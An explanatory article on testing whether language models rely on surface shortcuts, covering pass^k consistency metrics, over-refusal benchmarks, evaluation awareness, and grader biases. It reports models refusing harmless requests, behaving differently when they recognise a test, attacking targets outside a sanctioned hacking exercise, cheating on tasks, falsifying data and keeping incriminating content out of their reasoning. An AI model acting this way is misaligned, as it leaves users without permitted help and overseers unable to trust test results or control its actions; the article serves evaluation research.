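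The researchers had planned to accept only the intended answer to each riddle, but some altered riddles also had valid trick answers. They accepted these in their main results, and the drop appeared under both marking rules. A language model marked the responses and agreed closely with a person on a sample of 240. The tested models answered without extended reasoning, so the size of the drop may not apply to models that reason at length first.

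Not every study finds such a contrast. On Studdiford and Lupyan's everyday questions, people scored 92% when an event had its usual effect, such as a stove heating the soup on it when turned on, but only 79% after a small edit meant that the effect no longer followed. People could also usually work out that the soup was on the table when told that it got colder, but they often failed to choose "colder" when told that it was on the table. A model with a similar 13-point drop may well be using a shortcut, but the drop would not show that it reasons less reliably than people.

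When no answer is strictly correct, testers can also use people's judgments as the standard. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), people judged it much less moral to campaign for the release of rightfully convicted prisoners than wrongfully convicted ones, while models largely rated the two as equally moral. The people's ratings show that the edit changed something important, so a tester doesn't have to assume it did.

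A human baseline is more useful for detecting faulty questions than for measuring how hard a question is for a model. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), people did worst on mathematics (76%) and best on questions about images (84%), while models did best on mathematics (98%) and worst on images (83%). A reviewer attributed 244 of the 248 wrong human answers to human error rather than faulty questions. When the analysis was limited to questions that all four human testers had answered correctly, requiring models to answer consistently lowered their accuracy almost as much as it had across all the questions, so faulty questions probably do not explain the drop. But a question that is easy for people may still be hard for a model for reasons unrelated to its wording, such as a small detail in a picture.

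### A checklist of controls

A tester can usually check the rival explanations with a few additions to the original test. The last column gives the result that makes each explanation less likely.

| Rival explanation | Control | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Ask the originals twice, and use a paired test | Edits turn far more right answers wrong than repeats do |
| A few unusual originals | Use a mixed model, or resample whole questions with their variants | The drop appears across many originals |
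| Harder questions | Match the numbers and steps, and add an equally hard version without the misleading feature | Only the misleading version lowers the score |
| Faulty questions | Have people answer them, and prove that every puzzle has a solution | People get right the questions that the model gets wrong |
| Answer-format errors | Count refusals and unreadable answers separately, and try a second format | The rate of missing answers is the same for both versions |
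| A preference for one answer | Report accuracy separately for each right answer | The drop appears whichever answer is right |
| Output limits | Record where responses end, and split long tasks into parts | The mistakes come well before the limit |
| A biased grader | Have people mark a sample of both versions without seeing the grader's verdicts | The drop is about the same with human marking |

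## Do the strongest models of 2026 still fail?

The strongest models still fail, though the best now make few mistakes on short written questions and more on pictures. The broadest evidence on the newest models comes from *Humanity's First Exam*, Google's test of questions that are easy for people. On a single try, the five best of the 18 models tested answered 96–98% of the questions correctly. The same five averaged 85.8% when a model had to get every question in a family right on every try.

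The exam has 136 item families with four questions each. In one family, every question comes with a picture of multicoloured lettering. One question asks for the colour of the second letter in each word, and another asks for the colour of every vowel. These are separate tasks of the same kind, with different answers, so a model that fails one has not necessarily been misled by a change of wording.

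To build the exam, the researchers wrote questions about simple skills such as counting objects and sorting lists. They kept a question only if at least one of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, got it wrong at least once in four tries. They then wrote a family of variants for each question and kept the variants that at least one of seven models failed. Four people tried the first question in each family, and the researchers dropped the family if more than one person got that question wrong. A final check for ambiguous questions and wrong answer keys removed 115 of the remaining 251 families.

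### Right once or right every time

*pass@k* is the share of tasks a model solves at least once in k tries. It suits work where someone can check several answers and keep a good one. *pass^k* is the share a model solves in every one of k tries, which matters more when nobody checks. The exam gave each model six tries at each question and estimated both measures from c, the number of right answers:

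pass@4 = 1 − C(6 − c, 4) ÷ C(6, 4)

pass^4 = C(c, 4) ÷ C(6, 4)

C(6, 4) is the number of ways to choose four of the six tries, which is 15. A single wrong answer has no effect on pass@4 but lowers pass^4 by two thirds:

| Right answers out of 6 | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 83% | 100% | 33% |
| 4 | 67% | 100% | 7% |
| 3 | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 17% | 67% | 0% |
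| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The 85.8% figure is an average of *family pass^4*, which multiplies the pass^4 scores of the four questions in a family. It therefore requires sixteen right answers, from four tries at each of four questions. Suppose a model gets three of the questions right on all six tries and the fourth right on five. It is right 23 times out of 24 (96%), but its family pass^4 is 1 × 1 × 1 × ⅓, or 33%.

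A model that made mistakes at random on 3% of its tries would get all sixteen right 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). A model that always failed the same 3% of questions, scattered across the families, would get all sixteen right 89% of the time (0.97⁴), because its four tries at any question would always agree. The top five models averaged about 97% on a single try and 85.8% on all sixteen, which is much closer to 89% than to 61%, so most of their mistakes are repeatable.

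GPT-6.2 Astra, which came first with a family pass^4 of 92.4%, is the clearest case of a model failing the same questions repeatedly. Its pass@1, pass@4 and pass^4 scores were 97.8%, 97.9% and 97.5%, so it failed about 11 of the 544 questions nearly every time and made hardly any other mistakes. The much weaker GPT-6 Luna had a pass@4 of 85.4% and a pass^4 of 60.9%, so it got many questions right on some tries and wrong on others.

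The researchers conclude that leading models rarely lack the ability to do these tasks, because they scored 99–100% on *family pass@4*. But that measure requires only one right answer in sixteen, so a model that always fails one question and solves the other three gets full marks. The exam offers no evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra could have solved the questions it never solved.

### Questions chosen because models failed them

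The exam excludes questions that models always get right, which are probably most simple questions. Its scores therefore do not show how often a model fails on everyday questions.

A question could also easily pass the filter by accident. Five models each tried every candidate question four times, which gave 20 chances for an error. If each try had a 2% chance of a random error, about a third of ordinary questions would have qualified. The exam probably mixes questions that exploit a real weakness with questions that some model got wrong by chance. Newer models should do well on the questions missed by chance, which raises their scores, but may still fail the others if they share the weakness.

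Selection makes comparisons with older models less fair too. GPT-5.5 scored 51.7% on family pass^4, but it was one of the models whose mistakes the researchers used to select the questions. GPT-5.6 Sol, which they didn't use for selection, is a better comparison. It scored 54.2%, while the later GPT-6.2 Sol scored 86.9%. This is good evidence of rapid improvement, since 16 of the 18 models in the main results, including GPT-6.2 Sol, came out after the researchers finished writing the questions.

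Individual people were right 90.8% of the time on the first questions of the final 136 families, even after the researchers had removed the questions that people found hardest, so "easy for people" does not mean that people are always right. The best models did better on a single try. Nobody measured how often a person would get sixteen right in a row, so the results are not evidence that people are more consistent than the models.

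### Perception, slips and shortcuts

To classify the wrong answers of all 18 models, Claude Fable 5.2 read one failed response for each question that a model got wrong. It attributed 73% of wrong answers to visual perception, most often because the model had misjudged a position or direction (31%) or miscounted objects (23%). Gemini 4 Carbon repeated the classification and chose the same cause in 84% of cases. Pictures accompany 58% of the questions, which partly explains the 73%, but the models also did worse on those questions. GPT-6.2 Astra's family pass^4 was 8 points lower on families with pictures than on those without, and Claude Fable 5.1's was 46 points lower.

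In 40% of the cases that Claude examined, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. This suggests that the models often perceived roughly what was there, but not precisely enough. Shortcuts could also cause such errors. A model that relied on what dogs usually look like would be off by one if it reported four legs in a picture of a five-legged dog. A tester could separate the two causes by using pictures of dogs with three, four, five and six legs. Poor perception should produce errors in both directions, while the shortcut should produce the answer "four" every time.

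The most direct sign of shortcuts is that in 8% of wrong answers, the model solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise instead of reading the detail that had changed. These errors occurred in about 440 of the 58,752 tries, or less than 1%. But most of all tries involved no familiar puzzle, so the failure rate on altered puzzles could be much higher.

Different models also tended to fail the same question. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, which accounted for 78 wrong answers in 108 tries. The other three questions in the family produced 11 wrong answers combined. Random slips would not cluster like this, but a shared weakness or a fault in the question would cause such a cluster. The researchers checked this family by hand and found no fault.

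A few faulty questions would matter a lot at the top of the ranking. The four people tried only the first question in each family, so the exam has no human results for the other three quarters of its questions. GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon all scored 88.9% on the language and reasoning families, the score a model would get by answering 16 of the 18 families correctly every time. If all three models failed the same two families, people should try every question in those families before anyone treats the failures as evidence of a limit on what the models can do.

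Inconsistency and reliance on shortcuts are separate problems. A model that fails at random is unreliable, but its mistakes may not follow any surface feature. Models can also be consistent because they follow a shortcut every time, and they will then fail whenever the shortcut misleads.

Some failures are refusals rather than wrong answers. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer on 1.6% of its tries, although the questions were harmless. Counting those refusals as correct would raise its family pass^4 from 63.0% to 67.4%.

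### What does extra reasoning fix?

Many models have a setting that controls how much they reason before answering. The exam compared low and high settings, and the results differed greatly between subjects. The table shows family pass^4 at the low setting, then at the highest one tested.

| Model | Maths and symbols | Language and reasoning | Space and position | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 57.2 → 98.3 | 88.9 → 88.9 | 72.3 → 90.1 | 83.7 → 90.2 |
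| Gemini 4 Carbon | 55.1 → 97.5 | 63.1 → 83.7 | 67.9 → 73.1 | 66.8 → 69.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 77.7 → 83.3 | 76.3 → 83.3 | 53.8 → 74.3 | 58.3 → 62.4 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 85.5 → 93.3 | 88.9 → 83.7 | 50.4 → 62.4 | 62.1 → 47.9 |

The maths and symbols group includes tasks such as sorting a list, reversing a string of letters and obeying a rule about format. Each takes several small steps, and a model that writes them out is less likely to lose track. A model that has misread a picture, however, will probably keep reasoning from that misreading, however long it continues. Across the 18 models, more reasoning raised family pass^4 by 28.5 points on following strict instructions but by only 1.9 points on counting objects.

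Gemini 4 Hydrogen did worse on vision with more reasoning. This may be chance, because the vision group has only 51 families and the margins of error are about 13 points either way. The language and reasoning group has only 18 families, so one family changes the score by 5.6 points.

A little reasoning can raise a model's score considerably. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 8.0% with no reasoning, 36.6% at the low setting and 44.7% at the high one. GPT-6.2 Astra used an average of only 204 tokens per question at its highest setting, compared with 14 at its lowest. A company that lowers the reasoning setting to save money could therefore release a much less reliable product than the one it tested.

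These gains do not show that reasoning stops models from relying on shortcuts. Scores rose most in subjects where careful working would help anyone, and the exam has no pairs of matched questions, one with a misleading feature and one without. The smallest models still made procedural errors at their highest settings. They accounted for 111 of the 132 cases in which a model made a mistake while carrying out a simple text procedure. In 42 of the 132, the model worked out the right result but gave a different final answer.

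### Reworded instructions in longer tasks

An *agent* is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a customer database. An early mistake can spoil everything after it, so results on short questions may not carry over to agents. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models as agents, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They used 165 research tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. The airline set originally had 50 tasks, but earlier researchers had found errors in 24.

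To measure the effect of wording, the team had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each instruction, such as "end my plan" for "cancel my subscription". *Prompt robustness* compares accuracy on the paraphrases with accuracy on the originals:

Prompt robustness = accuracy on paraphrases ÷ accuracy on originals, up to a maximum of 1

An agent that completes 80% of the original tasks and 72% of the paraphrased ones scores 0.9. This is an invariance test, but the formula uses only the two averages, so changes in opposite directions can cancel out, as they did in Faghih and colleagues' maths problems. The cap also hides any overall improvement.

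Prompt robustness still varied substantially between models, and the latest ones generally improved only modestly. Most models coped well when the researchers made tools fail or changed the format of the data. Rabanser and colleagues find it surprising that agents can handle a broken tool but not a rephrased request. One possible reason is that a tool failure usually produces an error message that prompts the agent to try again, while nothing alerts it to a misunderstood request.

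The study's main finding is that reliability improved much more slowly than accuracy over 24 months of model releases. Reliability rose moderately on the customer-service tasks and barely on GAIA. The Princeton team's website reports the same result in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings*, and still lists sensitivity to paraphrasing as an important difference between models.

How much this should worry a tester depends on what "reliability" includes. The overall score averages consistency, robustness and how well an agent's stated confidence predicts its success. Consistency combines getting the same outcome each time, taking similar steps and using similar amounts of time and money, so an agent that always succeeds but takes different steps each time scores lower. Robustness to tool failures was already near its maximum for most models, so it could not rise much.

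The formula for consistent outcomes also separates reliability from success. For each task, it is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of five tries that succeed:

| Successes out of 5 | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.04 |
| 0 | 1 |

An agent that always fails is as consistent as one that always succeeds. If a model completes a task three times in five and its predecessor never completed it, the newer model is more accurate but less consistent on that task. This could partly explain why smaller models often matched or beat larger ones on consistency, although the researchers suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task. In *Humanity's First Exam*, which gives no credit for consistent failure, larger models were generally more reliable.

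The consistency score cannot detect shortcuts, because under its formula an agent that makes the same shortcut error on all five tries at a task gets full marks for that task. The paraphrase test is more relevant, but a drop in score could come from paraphrases that left out a detail. The results also predate GPT-6 and Gemini 4, whose large gains on short questions may or may not extend to agents.

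### Which failures have faded?

Trick questions used to fool language models reliably. SimpleBench contains more than 200 multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, some of them written to mislead. Its website used to say that people outperformed every model tested, scoring 83.7% against 81.9% for the best model, Claude Fable. The site has now crossed out that claim and the words "Still Surpasses" in its subtitle, which suggests that a newer model has matched or beaten the human score.

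The human score comes from only nine people. If their individual scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, the 95% confidence interval for the average would extend about 8 points either way, so even the old gap of 1.8 points would be well within the margin of error. Models now do about as well as this small group on SimpleBench's trick questions, but the benchmark doesn't pair each one with a plain question, so it can't show how many of the models' remaining errors come from the trick.

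Mistakes have declined most in short, step-by-step text tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Carbon all scored 97–98% on the maths and symbols families when they had enough room to reason. Even the strongest models still make errors in reading pictures, and agents in mid-2026 were still sensitive to paraphrased instructions. Models from 2026 could also still be misled by a correct answer that followed bad reasoning. Claude Fable 5 misjudged about one in six of the flawed solutions that Sun and colleagues gave it.

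The main studies of several well-known shortcuts did not test the current models. Apple's test of irrelevant clauses covered models only up to o1-preview, and the "unpuzzles" covered models only up to 2025. The altered riddles and Shaib and colleagues' grammar test don't show how models perform when they reason at length. WhatIfBench is more recent but does not isolate shortcuts. The newest models may well do better on all of these tests, but high scores on other tests can't establish that.

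## Does safe behaviour rest on surface cues too?

A safety score can mislead in the same way as a mathematics score. A model may refuse a request because it contains an alarming word, or behave well because the scenario looks like a test. The program that grades the model may also rely on surface cues, so even well-designed questions can produce a misleading score.

### Refusing a word instead of a request

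Someone who asks "How to kill a python process" wants to stop a computer program written in Python. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses this question as an example of *over-refusal*, in which a model refuses harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. Training a model to refuse more harmful requests can make over-refusal worse.

XSTest, first released in 2023, was an early test for over-refusal. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) describes its prompts, and those of the later OR-Bench, as harmless in context but risky-sounding. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) introduced XSB, a newer test with 340 safe prompts and 240 unsafe ones. For some types of prompt, the researchers created contrast pairs by writing an unsafe version that removed or changed whatever made the safe one safe.

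A model that refused all 580 prompts would be useless, but it would get a perfect score on the unsafe ones. A model that refused only prompts with alarming words could do almost as well on the unsafe prompts if most of them contain such words. Testing on the safe prompts reveals both problems. A model that relies on alarming words may also answer harmful requests that don't contain them. Shaib and colleagues found that changing only the grammar of a prompt could make refusals less likely.

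*Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) reviews several explanations for why models over-refuse. Some researchers blame a fixation on particular words, while others think the prompts are ambiguous and the model lacks the context to interpret them. A tester could compare the Python question with two other harmless versions, one that says "stop" instead of "kill" and one that keeps "kill" but explains that the program has frozen. If only the first change prevents the refusal, the word is the likely cause. If the explanation also prevents it, ambiguity probably contributed.

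### Needless refusals and missed harms

Anthropic measures both kinds of error with separate sets of harmful and harmless prompts, covering 16 policy areas in seven languages. The table shows results for Claude Sonnet 5 from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Each cell gives the figure for the model alone, then the figure with the system prompt (standing instructions) used on claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service.

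| Model | Harmful prompts handled safely | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.65% → 99.20% | 0.59% → 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% → 98.51% | 0.01% → 0.49% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.46% → 98.79% | 0.35% → 0.55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.71% → 98.29% | 0.40% → 0.99% |

The system prompt made every model safer on harmful prompts and more likely to refuse harmless ones. For Sonnet 5, it prevented 255 harmful responses per 10,000 harmful prompts and added 95 refusals per 10,000 harmless ones. If people sent more than about 2.7 harmless prompts of this kind for every harmful one, the added refusals would outnumber the prevented harmful responses. The system prompt may still be worth using, because a harmful response can do far more damage than a refusal, but judging that requires measuring both rates.

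These low refusal rates do not rule out that a model refuses some prompts because of particular words. The harmless prompts are about sensitive subjects, but they are not matched with harmful prompts that use the same words. A low overall rate can also include a high rate in one area. If the 16 areas had equal numbers of prompts, Sonnet 5's overall rate of 0.59% could mean that it refused 9% of harmless prompts in one area and none elsewhere. Anthropic found that the increase since Sonnet 4.6 was concentrated in prompts about explosives, including some about safety procedures and regulations.

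The same model can seem excellent or poor depending on which kind of error is counted. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the model helped with harmless and dual-use security tasks (those with both good and bad uses) more often than any other model tested, but it also refused malicious requests least often. On security-related coding tasks, Sonnet 5 refused both malicious and harmless requests more often than Sonnet 4.6. A change in general caution could produce either pattern without any improvement in telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

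Improvement on both measures is better evidence that a model distinguishes the two. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports such an improvement over GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. However, OpenAI builds its main safety benchmarks around cases that its existing models handled badly. This may favour newer models, as question selection did in Google's *Humanity's First Exam*.

Users may also encounter refusals that do not come from the model. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it added filters that sent some requests to an older model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) acknowledged that the filters would sometimes catch harmless requests and said they were triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Some of those interventions were justified, so this figure is an upper limit on the share of sessions with needless ones. Sonnet 5's scores in the table were measured without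 the safeguards used in the finished product, so a tester who wants to know what users will experience needs to test the whole system.

### How do testers detect evaluation awareness?

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It can make a safety score too high or too low. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) explains that a model may behave well because it recognizes that it is being tested, or badly because it recognizes that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

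Testers have three main ways to detect whether a model recognises a test. The simplest is to show the model a record of a conversation and ask whether it was a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Berglund and colleagues in which leading models answered this question correctly at rates well above chance. But the question may prompt the model to notice something it overlooked during the original conversation.

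Testers can also search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but this misses any awareness that the model doesn't put into words. To look for that, they can examine the model's activations. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), probes distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones in all six models studied, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. However, the models may not use the information that the probes detected.

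Anthropic examined Claude Mythos Preview with a tool that translates activations into short descriptions, such as "This appears to be a simulated AI safety evaluation". In behavioural tests, the descriptions showed signs of test awareness in 7.6% of the model's turns, mostly where its text did not mention it, and ambiguous signs in another 9.4%. In real coding sessions inside the company, such signs appeared in only 7 of about 2,700 turns. The difference suggests that the tool detects something about tests, but its results agreed only weakly with those of a separate probe. Everyday coding is also a mild comparison for tests about dangerous situations, and the model might mistake real emergencies for tests more often.

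Reported rates vary widely:

| Model | What the evaluators counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Test transcripts with notable written awareness | About 6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Test turns with written or internal signs of awareness | 7.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Replayed coding tasks with written awareness | 9.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Tests of deception and sabotage, at the highest reasoning setting, with written awareness | 50.6% |
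| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Test transcripts where internal signs of awareness were linked to a choice | 43% |

These figures cannot rank the models because the evaluators counted different things. The two rows for Astra show how much the rate depends on the test. The 50.6% comes from Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that tested Astra for OpenAI. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the figure for Mythos 5.2 from the model's system card. The figure rose from 35% for Mythos 5.1, but cheema objects that the card barely indicates whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

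### Making the test more realistic

One response is to remove the cues that reveal a test. Anthropic gave Sonnet 5 three kinds of scenario: some based on real coding sessions, some invented but run in a real coding environment, and some in which another model simulated everything. It then checked how well internal probes and a follow-up question to the model could distinguish each kind from real use.

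Both measures worked best on the fully simulated scenarios. The probes could not separate scenarios based on real sessions from the sessions themselves. The follow-up question could to some extent, but it could not identify the invented scenarios in a real coding environment. Anthropic concludes that starting from real sessions makes tests more realistic, but points out that some dangerous situations have no real session to start from. The comparison measured only recognition, not whether Sonnet 5 behaved differently in the more realistic scenarios.

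OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its staff's work. It kept each conversation up to the last turn and had GPT-6 Astra write a new ending, while another model simulated the responses of software tools. GPT-5.6 Sol then compared each simulated ending with the real one and mistook the simulated one for real 42.6% of the time. The rate would be 50% if it couldn't tell them apart, so the replays were fairly convincing, at least to that judge.

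An automatic monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's replays and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's, a reduction of 53%. More of Astra's replays mentioned being tested (9.6%, compared with 2.8%), so awareness of being tested might explain its better behaviour. When OpenAI excluded every task on which either model showed this awareness in writing, the reduction was about 57%, so written awareness does not explain the improvement. Awareness that Astra did not put in writing could still explain it, particularly since OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning.

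### Does awareness change behaviour?

The most direct way to find out is to suppress the awareness and repeat the test. Anthropic did this with an early version of Mythos Preview:

1. It recorded the model's activations on prompts in which an agent realizes that it is being tested, and on similar prompts in which the agent does not.
2. It calculated the average difference between the two sets, which served as an internal signature of awareness.
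3. It partly subtracted this signature from the model's activations during the behavioural tests.
4. As a control, it subtracted differences that had nothing to do with testing, such as that between "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station".

Anthropic repeated this with two related signatures, one for being monitored and one for behaving differently when watched. Suppressing these signatures led to moderately more misbehaviour, mainly because the model became more willing to help with misuse. Deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. The original score was therefore somewhat too favourable, but even with its awareness suppressed, the model misbehaved less than the older Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did normally.

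A small experiment on a newer model found a much larger effect. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used a task designed to tempt a model to cheat, and added one line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating fell from 34% of attempts to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The result comes from one task and a few days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative. The model may also have taken the line as a hint to behave well. Repeating the experiment with a line saying the benchmark measures speed would help separate the effect of that hint from the effect of knowing about the test.

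Other results are mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites Schoen and colleagues, who found that adding or removing remarks about testing in a model's reasoning changed how often it took covert actions, and Knecht and colleagues, who found that similar changes had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. Both findings can be right because the models and behaviours differed. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Nayan and colleagues found that recognizing a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. A high rate of awareness is therefore a reason to measure its effect, but it does not prove that the score is wrong.

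Awareness of being tested may also make a model look worse than it is. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes cases where internal readings suggested that the model thought a scenario was fake and knowingly took a forbidden action. In other cases, the model suspected a test without saying so and behaved well.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GPT-6 Astra on simulated hacking exercises. When the instructions didn't mention internet access, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often considered whether the environment was simulated, sometimes after noticing real inaccuracies in it. If Astra attacks only when it correctly identifies a simulation, the test overstates the danger. But in earlier incidents, models from other developers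 wrongly described real systems as simulated before exceeding their instructions, so a model's judgement that a system is simulated would not be a reliable safeguard.

By contrast, OpenAI reported at Astra's release that the model never went beyond its authorized target in the company's own test for similar behaviour, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time. The two tests used different scenarios and instructions, so their results do not contradict each other. AISI's result shows that a model that always stays within its limits in one scenario may still exceed them in another.

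If a model recognizes that it is being tested, its measured rate of misbehaviour could be too low. Suppose it misbehaves in 10 of 1,000 test runs and recognizes the test in 500 of the 1,000. If it always behaves well when it recognizes a test, all 10 failures came from the other 500 runs, and the true rate may be 2% instead of 1%. Awareness in half the runs would therefore hide at most half of the misbehaviour, provided that the testers found every case of awareness and the model was equally likely to recognize mild and tempting scenarios. The second condition is doubtful, because Mythos Preview showed especially high rates of unspoken awareness in scenarios about being shut down or acting with great freedom when the stakes were high. However, Anthropic saw no obvious difference between its safety scores on those scenarios and on others.

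Apollo found that Astra falsified data in 0.17% of runs of one task, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend), because awareness of being tested was so common and the testing period was only three days. OpenAI suggests that evaluators treat a test in which a model reasons about how it will be graded or monitored like a contaminated test.

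### When the grader takes a shortcut

Developers often use a classifier to grade thousands of responses or to monitor a model in use. Like a probe, it can learn a shortcut from its training examples. Suppose a developer wants to detect *sycophancy*, in which a model flatters users or agrees with their mistakes. If every sycophantic example involves a user who wants validation, and no honest example does, two rules fit the data equally well. A classifier that learned to detect such users would behave as follows:

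| | Sycophantic reply | Honest reply |
|---|---|---|
| User seeks validation | Flagged, as in training | Wrongly flagged |
| User does not | Missed | Not flagged, as in training |

A test drawn from the same source as the training data would contain only the two correct cases, so the classifier could get a perfect score and still miss sycophancy towards everyone else.

The researchers who trained a model on Spanish code and English prose tried to predict which feature a classifier would learn. They tested pairs of 37 features, including language, tone, lying and sycophancy, and trained a classifier for each pair on examples in which the two features always occurred together. They then separated the features and recorded which one the classifier followed. From the results, they gave each feature a *strength*, a number that works like a chess rating:

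Average preference for feature A over feature B ≈ strength of A − strength of B

The preference is measured in log-odds, so a difference of 3 means odds of about 20 to 1 (e³) in favour of the stronger feature. The researchers also predicted the winner of each pair using strengths calculated without that pair, and were right for 92.4% of pairs with retrained language models and 96.5% with probes.

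Lying, sycophancy and harmfulness were among the weakest features, so a classifier meant to detect them is likely to learn something more conspicuous if the training examples allow it. Telling a retrained model which feature to look for usually helped, but barely affected the probes. Most of the experiments used a small model with 1.7 billion parameters, and harmfulness did better against other features in a larger one. The features also matched perfectly in training, which is less common in real data. The project's lead researcher gave the overall account about an 80% chance of being right.

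The measures of evaluation awareness may have the same weakness. Anthropic's probes gave higher awareness scores to real sessions written by other models than to real sessions written by Sonnet 5. Neither group contained tests, so the probes must have been responding partly to something else. The follow-up question gave the opposite ranking.

Labels and stock phrases can also influence graders. In one invariance test, Anthropic had Mythos 5.1 grade records of bad behaviour, sometimes telling it that Claude had produced them and sometimes that another company's model had. It was more lenient when told that the author was Claude, but by only 0.1 points out of 10. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) examines signs of refusal as a cue for guard models, which classify text as safe or unsafe. A tester can check for reliance on this cue by including refusals without the usual apology and harmless answers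 that contain an apology.

Surface cues can mislead people too. When a grader flagged some of Fable 5.2's attempts as cheating, peralice at first assumed the grader was wrong, because the model's descriptions of its work sounded honest. A closer look showed the numbers in the descriptions differed from those in the code.

### What does a good safety score support?

The answer depends on which of these shortcuts the testers have checked for and found to have little effect:

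| Shortcuts ruled out | What a good score supports |
|---|---|
| None | The grader approved of the model's responses to these prompts under test conditions |
| Word-triggered refusals | The same, and the model distinguishes harmful from harmless requests with similar wording |
| Effects of evaluation awareness | The same as with no checks, and the grader would probably approve of similar responses outside a test |
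| Shortcuts in the grader | The model really did respond safely, but perhaps because of alarming words or signs of a test |
| All three | The model will probably respond about as safely to similar requests in real use |

Even the last conclusion applies only to situations like those tested, and it gives little information about rare failures. If a model makes no mistakes in 500 independent tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.6% (3 ÷ 500, a standard approximation for the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). The second check is also the hardest to complete. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

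## How should an evaluation protocol change?

An ordinary evaluation asks a fixed set of questions once and reports the average score. To find out whether a model relies on shortcuts, and whether an attempted fix has worked, evaluators need a longer procedure:

1. State the claim that the score must support.
2. Audit the existing test.
3. List the shortcuts the model might use.
4. Build item families that separate each shortcut from the task.
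5. Fix the analysis and the pass marks before seeing any results.
6. Run every question several times.
7. Examine the failures.
8. Fix the model.
9. Retest it on families it has never seen.

Official guidance covers only part of this. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the first public draft of NIST AI 800-2 in January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. The draft contains voluntary advice for staff who run benchmarks. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) summarizes that advice as documenting what is being measured, reporting how uncertain the scores are and avoiding claims that go beyond the test. No final version seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

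In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published a second document, *Best Practice*. The network (formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes) has ten members, including the US, the UK and the EU. *Best Practice* builds on the NIST draft and gives outside evaluators more detail on running existing tests. It does not cover how to build new tests or interpret results, so the steps on shortcuts, item families and retesting are based mainly on research such as HANS and GSM-Symbolic.

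### State the claim and audit the test

In this invented example, a clinic is testing an assistant that marks patients' messages as urgent or routine. A testable claim would be that when an adult patient writes in English about a symptom, the assistant correctly marks at least 95% of urgent messages and at least 90% of routine ones, however the patient words them. "The assistant understands medical messages" is too vague to test. Two nurses decide which messages are urgent.

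This claim specifies the users, the standard and the kind of change that should not matter. It does not cover children, other languages or photographs, so a good score would not be evidence about them. It also does not cover what happens when a busy nurse relies on the assistant's label, which would need a different kind of study.

Benchmark builders often leave such claims vague. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks for *construct validity*, the degree to which a test score supports claims about the ability the test is meant to measure. About 78% of the benchmarks included a definition of that ability, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% included evidence that the test was valid, and only 16% included uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

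These percentages are approximate because two reviewers who coded the same 46 papers agreed only moderately (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The review covered only papers from leading conferences, so it doesn't show how carefully companies design their private tests.

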